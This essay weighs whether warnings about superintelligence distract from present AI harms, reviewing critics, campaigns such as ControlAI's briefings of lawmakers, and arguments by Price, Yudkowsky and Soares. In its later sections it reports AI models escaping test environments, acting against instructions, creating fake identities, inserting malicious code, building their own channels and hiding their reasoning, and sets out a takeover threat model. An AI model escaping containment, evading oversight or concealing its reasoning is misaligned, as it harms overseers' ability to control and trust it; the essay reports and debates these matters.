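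People who let ChatGPT write for them had trouble quoting the essay simply because they had written less of it, a point Stanković and colleagues raise when discussing ownership. Explaining why they could not recite it does not require a theory of the brain. The finding does fit the experiments on learning, since a student who has not composed an argument has missed some practice. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* drew a similar but more modest lesson, that AI seemed to help people who had done the hard thinking first.

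Critics often accuse people who warn of superintelligence of hype. The MIT case shows that a warning about present, human-centered risk can be exaggerated just as quickly. The measured effect was small and uncertain, but the case had what an exaggerated story needs, a familiar product and a victim every reader could identify with.

### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

People have long worried about mental aids. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who fears that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. Writing did replace a good deal of memorizing, but hardly anyone would give it up to reverse that. Perhaps chatbots will seem as harmless in a century.

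Sharma and colleagues accept that losing a skill is not bad in itself. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation, they write, is no less empowered. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. Much of what people hand to AI will not involve such skills. An office worker who forgets how to format a spreadsheet, for example, has probably lost nothing important.

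Liu and colleagues reply that people need some basic skills to learn others. Children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no adult needs to divide fractions by hand. But calculators raised the same problem, and schools handled it by teaching arithmetic first and allowing calculators later. A similar approach may work for AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* summarizes an experiment on creative problem-solving in which people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT did best when they later worked alone.

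The comparison with calculators is weaker for judgment. A calculator is almost never wrong, so its users can safely forget long division. Language models make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, and a reader can't catch them without some of the knowledge the model was supposed to replace. A chatbot can also do all of the reasoning, while a calculator leaves a person to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. As models become more accurate, they will get closer to calculators in reliability, but they will also take over more of the reasoning.

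The comparison with calculators and satellite navigation fails altogether for emotional reliance, because people don't confide in those tools and the tools don't tell users that they are prophets. Television, gambling and bad company are closer precedents, and societies have handled them less successfully than they handled the effect of calculators on arithmetic.

Few of the experiments compare AI with earlier tools, because most compare it with no help at all. Liu and colleagues did not have a third group do the fractions with a calculator. If such a group had done just as badly once the calculator was taken away, the result would apply to tools in general. The MIT study came closer by including a group that used a search engine, whose members could quote their own essays about as well as people who had used no tools. That suggests that chatbots differ from at least one earlier aid, although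 the evidence is limited to how well 18 people in each group remembered what they had written.

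## The case that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

People who think AI is already doing harm, by weakening skills or in some other way, could simply ignore those who worry about superintelligence. Many object instead, because they believe this worry costs today's victims something. They usually make the argument in a sentence or two, but it needs at least four premises:

1. Attention is limited.
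2. Existential risk takes a large share of the attention that AI gets.
3. Present harms get less attention as a result.
4. Present harms deserve that attention more.

If all four premises are true, people should talk less about superintelligence and more about present harms. The last premise is a judgment about priorities, and the others are factual claims. Even if existential risk takes a large share of limited attention, present harms may get as much attention as they did before. A newspaper might make room for stories about extinction by dropping stories about new phones.

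### Why present harms might deserve more attention

The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price quotes and attacks both phrases in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan, also contrasts the "actual" suffering of workers with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, described Amazon warehouses where handheld devices plan workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. He also pointed to the hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child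 abuse and sexual violence so that AI can learn to filter it out.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and rejected the existential worry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and Ball wrote that the figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". Ball wanted urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections.

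Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reached a similar conclusion without sharing that view. He said in the interview *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but that there were "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen. One was whether employers would use AI to help workers or to replace them. He also wanted people to discuss what AI could do well, such as tutoring any child in any subject.

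New evidence that superintelligence was dangerous would therefore damage Ball's case badly and Mollick's much less. Mollick's case requires only that other subjects deserve a bigger share of attention than they get, which could be true even if extinction is a serious possibility. This makes it the more robust argument, but also the more modest one, because it gives nobody a reason to stop talking about superintelligence.

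### Distraction from who is to blame

Some critics think the superintelligence frame does damage even when everyone is discussing the same event. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models. Many news reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball preferred the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account, in which the story is about a company with poor security. Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

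This develops a 2023 complaint by Gebru, Bender and colleagues that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from companies to their products. It is a good complaint about the reporting, but it doesn't rule out the danger, because Ball also says that the model acted "in defiance of instructions" from its engineers. The missing safeguards explain how the model could get out, but someone worried about superintelligence would also want to know why it tried.

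In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call the two loudest groups in the debate "two sides of the same coin": "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommended the passage to anxious readers. Bender and Hanna argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. The description fits executives who warn about AI while building it, but it fits the Future of Life Institute poorly, because an organization that calls for a ban on superintelligence can hardly think it inevitable.

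### Minds, news and institutions

Talk of superintelligence could draw attention away from present harms in people's minds, in the news or in institutions, and attention is limited differently in each. A person can worry about both AI companions and extinction, but a news broadcast has a fixed number of minutes. Institutions have limited money, staff and time. Money is the easiest of these to increase, while a legislature can hardly increase its time at all.

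Evidence about distraction among the public, in the press or in legislatures does not settle whether it happens in the other two. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, for example, ran survey experiments that measured readers' worries. The results can't show what an editor left out or which bill a committee postponed. A legislature might also neglect present harms that most voters care about.

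Mollick told Mills that if people direct their panic toward extinction, they won't be able to talk about anything else. Mollick was also "shocked" at how rarely journalists reported what workers and managers thought, compared with what people in technology thought. These are one well-placed observer's impressions, and testing them would require counting news stories.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development because of existential risk. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because Americans of all political views were starting to unite against data centers and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

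If the warnings drew attention away from data centers, the effect was small. Two months later, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, still called opposition to data centers one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand had all temporarily halted construction. Protesters' posters combined killer robots with surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use, which suggests that one protest can include both kinds of worry. But people who live near a data center notice it every day, while people whom a lender's software has turned down are scattered and may not know why it happened, so the warnings might more easily draw attention away from their problem.

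O'Sullivan made the most specific claims about institutions. Many concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. Some of its supporters conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more than relieving present suffering, because so many future lives are at stake. The movement's donors have put a great deal of money into AI safety research, and its members have taken jobs in governments and AI companies. O'Sullivan wrote that young researchers see "where the money and prestige lie" and choose their subjects accordingly.

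In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) guessed that doomers had raised close to a billion dollars or more. That money was diverted from work on present harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded such work. A young computer scientist who studies superintelligence but might otherwise have studied biased software is a real loss to research on present harms. O'Sullivan's claim about careers is therefore more convincing than the claim about money, though O'Sullivan did not measure either effect.

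### A test of the argument

Philosophers and other scholars have rarely examined the distraction argument at length. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to fill the gap. They collected what critics had said in the media and proposed that talk of existential risk might distract people through four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
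- It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported".

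Swoboda and colleagues' answer is strongest on investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the rise, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both the investment and the fear. They made a similar point about the prominence of executives in policy debates, which is common in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies had plenty of influence without warning that their products might cause human extinction.

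Their evidence on legislation is thinner. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, but this shows only that one governor was not distracted in one year. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence *for* distraction, because its strictest rules applied to companies training the largest models. Both descriptions are accurate. Counting the subjects in a law is a poor way to measure what lawmakers cared about, because it ignores how strict the rules on each subject are. O'Sullivan also writes as if the order were still in force, although President Trump had revoked it eleven months before the essay appeared.

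Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased, judging by Google searches and continued funding for organizations in the field. Critics could still be right that this talk distracts from present harms. If attention to biased software rose by 10 percent in a year when it would otherwise have risen by 40, talk of existential risk could have slowed that growth without stopping it. Settling the question requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and neither side has one for news coverage or legislation.

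The researchers acknowledge that there could be some distraction. Someone focused on present harms might want companies to clean biased and abusive text out of their training data, while someone focused on existential risk might think that a waste of effort. They add that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park naturally emphasized existential risk, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution. That may be a good reason for the emphasis, but the researchers are still conceding that present harms came second there, as the trade unions had complained.

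One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A larger limitation is that all four effects concern companies, investors or politicians. Mollick could agree that none of them had occurred and still think that talk of doom was drawing attention away from present harms.

### Whether companies promote doom for their own benefit

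Many critics add that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because they gain from it. This is separate from the claim that such talk distracts from present harms, since companies could gain without anybody being distracted. Their warnings may also be true even if they benefit from giving them.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, accuses the heads of AI companies of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Meanwhile, Gebru says, they lobby to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this "regulatory capture", the usual term for an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it.

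Luccioni and LaCroix compare the fear of AI to a moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from a disreputable group, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that with AI, company heads and investors spread alarm about their own product, because saying that it could end civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power". On this view, even sincere protesters help the companies by talking about "AI" as a single powerful thing.

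Some evidence supports this. Executives have repeatedly warned about AI while racing to build it. O'Sullivan also recalls that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candor, employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". The episode suggests that concern about safety can give way when it threatens a company's business, but not that anyone invented the concern for profit.

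The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) collected evidence against this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander distinguished three motives that companies supposedly have for warning about AI: to advertise their product, to distract from present harms, and to persuade governments that only a few big companies can be trusted with AI. Alexander argued that if any of these were the real motive, people with a stake in the companies would be more alarmed than people without one.

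Warnings about catastrophe from AI do not seem to be driven by commercial interest. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

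The timing also makes it less likely that the warnings are marketing. Dario Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning from Anthropic. Few companies would advertise themselves with what Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote publicly. He said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

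The executives' call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. Lennard acknowledged that AI companies' share prices fell in the days around it, which counts against the idea that talk of doom is meant to raise them. But companies already in the lead might welcome a slowdown that also applied to their rivals. O'Sullivan had argued that forecasts of human-level AI in five to 20 years suited the industry because they were near enough to attract investment and "far enough away to defer necessary accountability". Warnings about the next few years suit the industry less well, since they give governments a reason to act at once.

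Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that companies made up the danger to sell products, but several of the critics never thought they had. Ball and Marcus both accept that many of those who warn are sincere, and Lennard thinks their sincerity is irrelevant. Marcus argues that a decade of doomer talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful whatever anyone intended, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" with each new warning. Resignations can't refute this claim, which is about the effects of the warnings and not the motives behind them. But Marcus offers no evidence that the warnings, rather than the products, attracted the money, and the rise of ChatGPT explains the investment at least as well.

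### How small a risk can deserve public attention

In his reply to *Nature*, Price proposes the principle of "big bang, low bar", which means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on showing that AI is likely to kill anyone. Price thinks people easily overlook this principle in public debates about all kinds of risk, and that the AI debate is an especially stark example.

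Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned the day before that the cold could make rubber seals fail. NASA officials were "appalled" at the advice to delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA's own engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

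Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, based on airlines. About 100,000 commercial flights a day result in perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one per 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. A one-in-10-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, and a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is over a million times Price's limit, so the risk would still be too high even if the estimate were far too high. The comparison is loose, because the airline figure covers a single flight and Hubinger's covers a decade of AI development, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap that large.

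Price argues that the two sides therefore have unequal burdens of proof. Someone who wants to take the risk seriously needs to show only that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain they are right. Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that certain.

An obvious objection is that the principle would let anyone demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed thief who gets a wallet by promising or threatening something enormous. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is true, but the question is then whether those claims are credible. Ball thinks Hubinger's claim is not. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), he quotes Bender's complaint about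 "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists assume that people who make a technology must know where it will lead. Marcus likewise doubts that AI researchers know much about how the world works outside their field.

Price admits that expertise was clearer in the *Challenger* case, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Still, critics who distrust the experts' estimates have no better ones. If nobody knows the probability, Price's principle gives a reason to keep investigating, because not knowing the probability is different from being confident that it is as low as one in 10 million.

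The principle is less useful for deciding how much attention the risk should get. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to be having one. Doctors accept these false alarms because missing a real heart attack is so much worse. But beds are limited, so a patient with a broken hip may wait longer because of the false alarms. The distraction argument is that present harms are neglected in the same way. Price's principle refutes the call in the *Nature* headline to stop talking about doomsday, but it does not show that Mollick is wrong to want more of the conversation to be about other things.

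Price would prefer not to divide efforts between present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Price argues that governments will have to regulate both, and that their decisions about AI now may limit their later choices. One set of institutions could therefore work on both, as Baum proposed in 2016. For instance, a security rule that kept OpenAI's model off Hugging Face would address Mitchell's complaint about the company and reassure people who fear what a more capable model might do.

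## The case for keeping superintelligence at the centre of the debate

Under Price's principle, people should take even a small chance of extinction seriously. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. If they are right, a public debate that starts with chatbots and homework starts in the wrong place, however real those harms are.

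Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, instead of writing its behavior line by line as they would with ordinary software. Nobody can yet read the model's aims from those numbers, so a model that does well in training may have aims that only resemble the ones its makers wanted. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims could find uses for the world's energy and materials, and it would have no particular reason to leave people enough to live on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose the resulting conflict, though they can't say how, just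 as a chess player can predict that a top program will win without being able to predict its moves.

The argument depends mostly on the step from imperfect training to lethal aims. Engineers, unlike evolution, can test a model, find behavior they don't want and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good test results prove little about a system powerful enough to resist correction, because it might behave well only until it has that power. Many people share their fear but not their confidence. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, for instance, still allows a good chance that engineers will succeed. By Price's principle, the danger would deserve attention even if disaster were less likely than the book claims.

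Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and have published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that some countries might go ahead anyway, so a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement also called for a ban, though not necessarily a permanent one. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, names Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among its unlikely allies. The wording may have helped to unite them, because the statement lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity before extinction. People who mainly fear for human work and self-respect could sign it if they also wanted a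 ban.

### Whether honesty requires talking about extinction

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they "actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. One practical reason, Soares argues, is that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so people who talk about extinction as if it were shameful to believe in teach their audience to treat it that way.

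Speakers do have a duty to be honest, but it requires less than this. It rules out using a teenager's suicide as a pretext for slowing down superintelligence, but someone who fears both dangers can honestly start with the one the audience knows. Vallor and Eisikovits have the same duty, and would be dishonest if they talked about extinction while believing that dependence was the larger danger. The duty doesn't settle which of these honest people a newspaper or a legislature should listen to first. It also applies to how confident speakers sound, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent misleads an audience by treating catastrophe as obvious.

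ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, has tried Soares's approach on politicians. Its staff began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024 and asked them to sign a short *Campaign Statement*. The *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

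*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that by mid-May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although MPs and their aides had told the campaigners at the start that nobody would. By February 2026, according to its sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to lawmakers and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

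An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, but dividing 125 by 160 would exaggerate their success rate because some lawmakers signed without a meeting. Of the lawmakers who had not yet signed when they met ControlAI, 48.5 percent went on to sign. The figures come from the campaign, and the writers declare a conflict of interest because their group works with ControlAI.

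ControlAI did not brief a comparable group of lawmakers on another topic, such as chatbots and teenagers, so its results cannot show whether talk of extinction is more persuasive. The lawmakers it briefed had also agreed to a meeting, typically of 45 minutes, and may have been more open to persuasion than those who ignored the invitation.

Lawmakers may have been influenced more by who gave the warning than by what it said. García Martínez advises campaigners to show lawmakers the list of famous people who have said AI could cause extinction, rather than assert it themselves, because lawmakers will ask how it could happen. A lawmaker can agree that experts have warned of extinction, and that the government should keep a promise, without thinking extinction is likely.

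The success rate also rose, from one in three to nearly one in two. The campaigners may have become better at explaining the danger, but García Martínez also reports that recruiting became easier once 40 or 50 colleagues had signed, and credits the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Not everyone signed for the same reason. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, spoke to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, about both existential risk and Britain's complete reliance on American and Chinese models. She wanted serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails. Researchers have tested extinction messages on the public under better controls.

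Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI in September 2026, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit developing or operating superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. The government rejected a ban. A month later, it was still struggling to agree on which risks its own rules should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

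Campaigns that collect lawmakers' signatures can win laws. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", one of the campaigns lgonza used for comparison, collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion and won a binding climate law in three and a half years. ControlAI recruited lawmakers quickly with only about three people working on Parliament, but it has not yet won a law.

### What rules for chatbots leave untouched

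The most practical reason for keeping superintelligence in view is that rules about how a chatbot treats its users do not limit how capable the next model can be. If OpenAI had done everything Adam Raine's father asked and made ChatGPT safe for every family, it could still have started training a more powerful model the next day.

Such rules also don't cover models that have no customers. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called "Model 2", which it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was already using it "heavily" for coding, generating data and multistep tasks that AI carries out on its own. A model that helps to build its successor could contribute to an intelligence explosion even if the public never uses it.

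A law against building superintelligence looks quite different. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, outlines a bill under which a new US agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, including development. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that tried to evade the ban would face a "corporate death penalty".

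Superintelligence needs laws of its own, but that doesn't mean those laws should come first. A ban on superintelligence would not have helped Adam Raine, who confided in a far less capable system. Some broader remedies could also address both present harms and superintelligence. Lawsuits over present harms could make a company more careful with everything it trains, and security rules could cover unreleased models too. The case for keeping superintelligence at the centre of the debate is strongest when a government has rules for chatbots and treats the whole problem of AI as solved.

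### Whether familiar harms make AI look manageable

Some people worry that governments will make that mistake. If "AI risk" makes lawmakers think of deepfakes and bad advice, they may use familiar tools such as fines, age limits and product recalls. These tools work after something has gone wrong, and Miotti and his allies think nobody could use them after a loss of control.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, replied to Miotti in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He compares AI to earlier inventions that were useful but dangerous, such as the printing press, railroads and nuclear energy. He points out that car accidents kill more than a million people a year, and that societies accept this while reducing the toll with seat belts, traffic lights and drunk-driving laws. But societies could make cars safer because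 they survived the accidents and learned from them. The comparison holds only if they would also survive AI's worst failures, which is the point in dispute.

Talk of present harms may not cause this confidence. García Martínez met a parliamentary aide who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and a lawmaker who was sure a company's board would stop anything unacceptable. Neither seems to have got their view from campaigners against present harms.

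One campaigner recalls that the damage done by social media persuaded some lawmakers to prepare early for AI. It made others give up, since a country that couldn't keep videos of suicides offline seemed unlikely to control something more powerful. Deepfakes led some to doubt existing laws and want to learn more. This single account suggests that present harms can encourage discussion of superintelligence as well as discourage it.

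### Whether superintelligence is still distant

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easier to predict how building superintelligence would end than when it will arrive, so their case does not depend on a date. Miotti argues separately for acting early because a ban may become harder to enforce. Today, almost all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centers use as much power as small cities, so satellites can find them. As algorithms improve and hardware shrinks, a group might need so little equipment that inspectors would not notice it. Governments could then lose their chance to enforce a ban before anyone had built a superintelligence.

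Most public warnings nevertheless give a date, usually within a few years. The main evidence for these short timelines is that AI has begun to help build AI. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped train itself and that Anthropic's Cowork tool had "built itself". By the end of the year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. If that trend continues, a company's progress will depend less on how many scientists it can hire and more on how many copies of its best model it can run.

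The trend does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. One exploratory model is weak evidence of a slowdown. Still, a laboratory can rely heavily on AI without each new model bringing a larger improvement than the last, and faster coding may not help much if researchers are waiting for computing power to run experiments.

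Employees' fears are a different kind of evidence because employees have seen models that the public hasn't. In September 2026, around the time of Coxon's resignation, Fortune (2026) quoted an insider as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had found them hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

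"Many employees" could be a large or small share of the staff, and people who work together may share assumptions as well as information. A model can also be too dangerous to release without being close to superintelligence. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The employees' fears are therefore better evidence that companies are struggling to control their current models than that superintelligence will arrive by a particular year. But they do weaken a common reason for setting the problem aside, the belief that engineers will have learned to control AI by the time it matters.

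### The case that superintelligence is out of reach

The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that AI companies are behaving dangerously but rejects almost everything else in this argument. He responded to the September warnings with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he argues, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and enlarging language models won't be enough. He regards the idea that models will work out the missing steps by improving themselves as an old futurist story that lets people avoid technical details.

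Newport blames that story for the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Like Mitchell, he faults OpenAI's precautions, but he also argues that its staff ran a hacking test because they saw it as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway, hoping that one will finish the course without crashing. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on, but not a catastrophe.

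Kaplan makes three arguments against the idea of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is a judgment, like beauty, rather than a quantity in which machines could overtake people. He thinks self-improvement always runs into limits. And he says that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so even a superintelligent one would wait for input. He notes that the model that attacked Hugging Face finished the task OpenAI had set and reported its results.

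Warnings about superintelligence do not depend on intelligence being a single scale. They require only that machines do better than people at one task after another, including hacking, persuasion and research. Limits on self-improvement are reassuring only if they lie close to human ability. Kaplan illustrates such limits with an imagined web browser that could never deliver a page before the user asks for it, but in his example the browser still becomes a hundred times faster, going from ten seconds to a tenth of a second.

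Recent events have overtaken some of what both men wrote:

- **Self-improvement as a story.** Newport could fairly have called this speculation a few years ago. AI now does part of the research, so the open question is how far the process will go.
- **Machines that wait for instructions.** Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents built their own message board during the summer's incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.
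- **Reasoning that people can read.** Kaplan says users can now "eavesdrop directly" on a chatbot's thinking. Researchers at Anthropic had already found in 2025 that models often used a hint to reach an answer and left it out of their written reasoning.
- **The failings of two odd companies.** Newport traces the danger to the beliefs of people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta has also reported that a model escaped from a test environment.

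Kaplan could answer that the unsanctioned actions were bugs, since he uses that word for any failure to carry out people's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept the word, because they argue that training produces these bugs and that one of them would be fatal in a powerful enough system. The remaining disagreement is over whether engineers can keep fixing such bugs.

Newport's central claim is harder to test. One of his readers replied that the leading models scored at most 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Language models have also settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Such results make it riskier to assume that an ability is out of reach, but they do not show that the same methods lead to superintelligence. Newport may still be right that important ideas are missing, though he can be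 less sure that people will have to find them without AI's help.

Kaplan's best objections concern the ban itself. No test separates a superintelligence from the models just below it, so inspectors would not know where to draw the line. Satellite images can show a data center but not whether it is training AI or streaming films. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker here, because enriched uranium has fewer innocent uses than computing power. A treaty would need inspectors inside the buildings and a limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. That limit might stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Kaplan's proposal that independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems has the same difficulty, because the experts would have to decide which systems count as powerful.

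Newport's position is closer to Miotti's than the title of his essay suggests, because both want AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence. Newport wants outside intervention because he doesn't believe OpenAI and Anthropic can reform themselves, and he wants them to make useful products instead. Miotti's concern is that the companies might succeed, whereas Newport objects to the damage they do while failing to build superintelligence.

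## The case that dependence is itself a way of losing control

Newport and Miotti disagree about whether a machine could ever take control from people. People could also hand over control one task at a time, because each handover saves money or effort. Those who fear this reject the choice between warning about dependence and warning about superintelligence, because they think dependence that spreads through enough institutions would end in the same loss of control that others expect from a sudden takeover.

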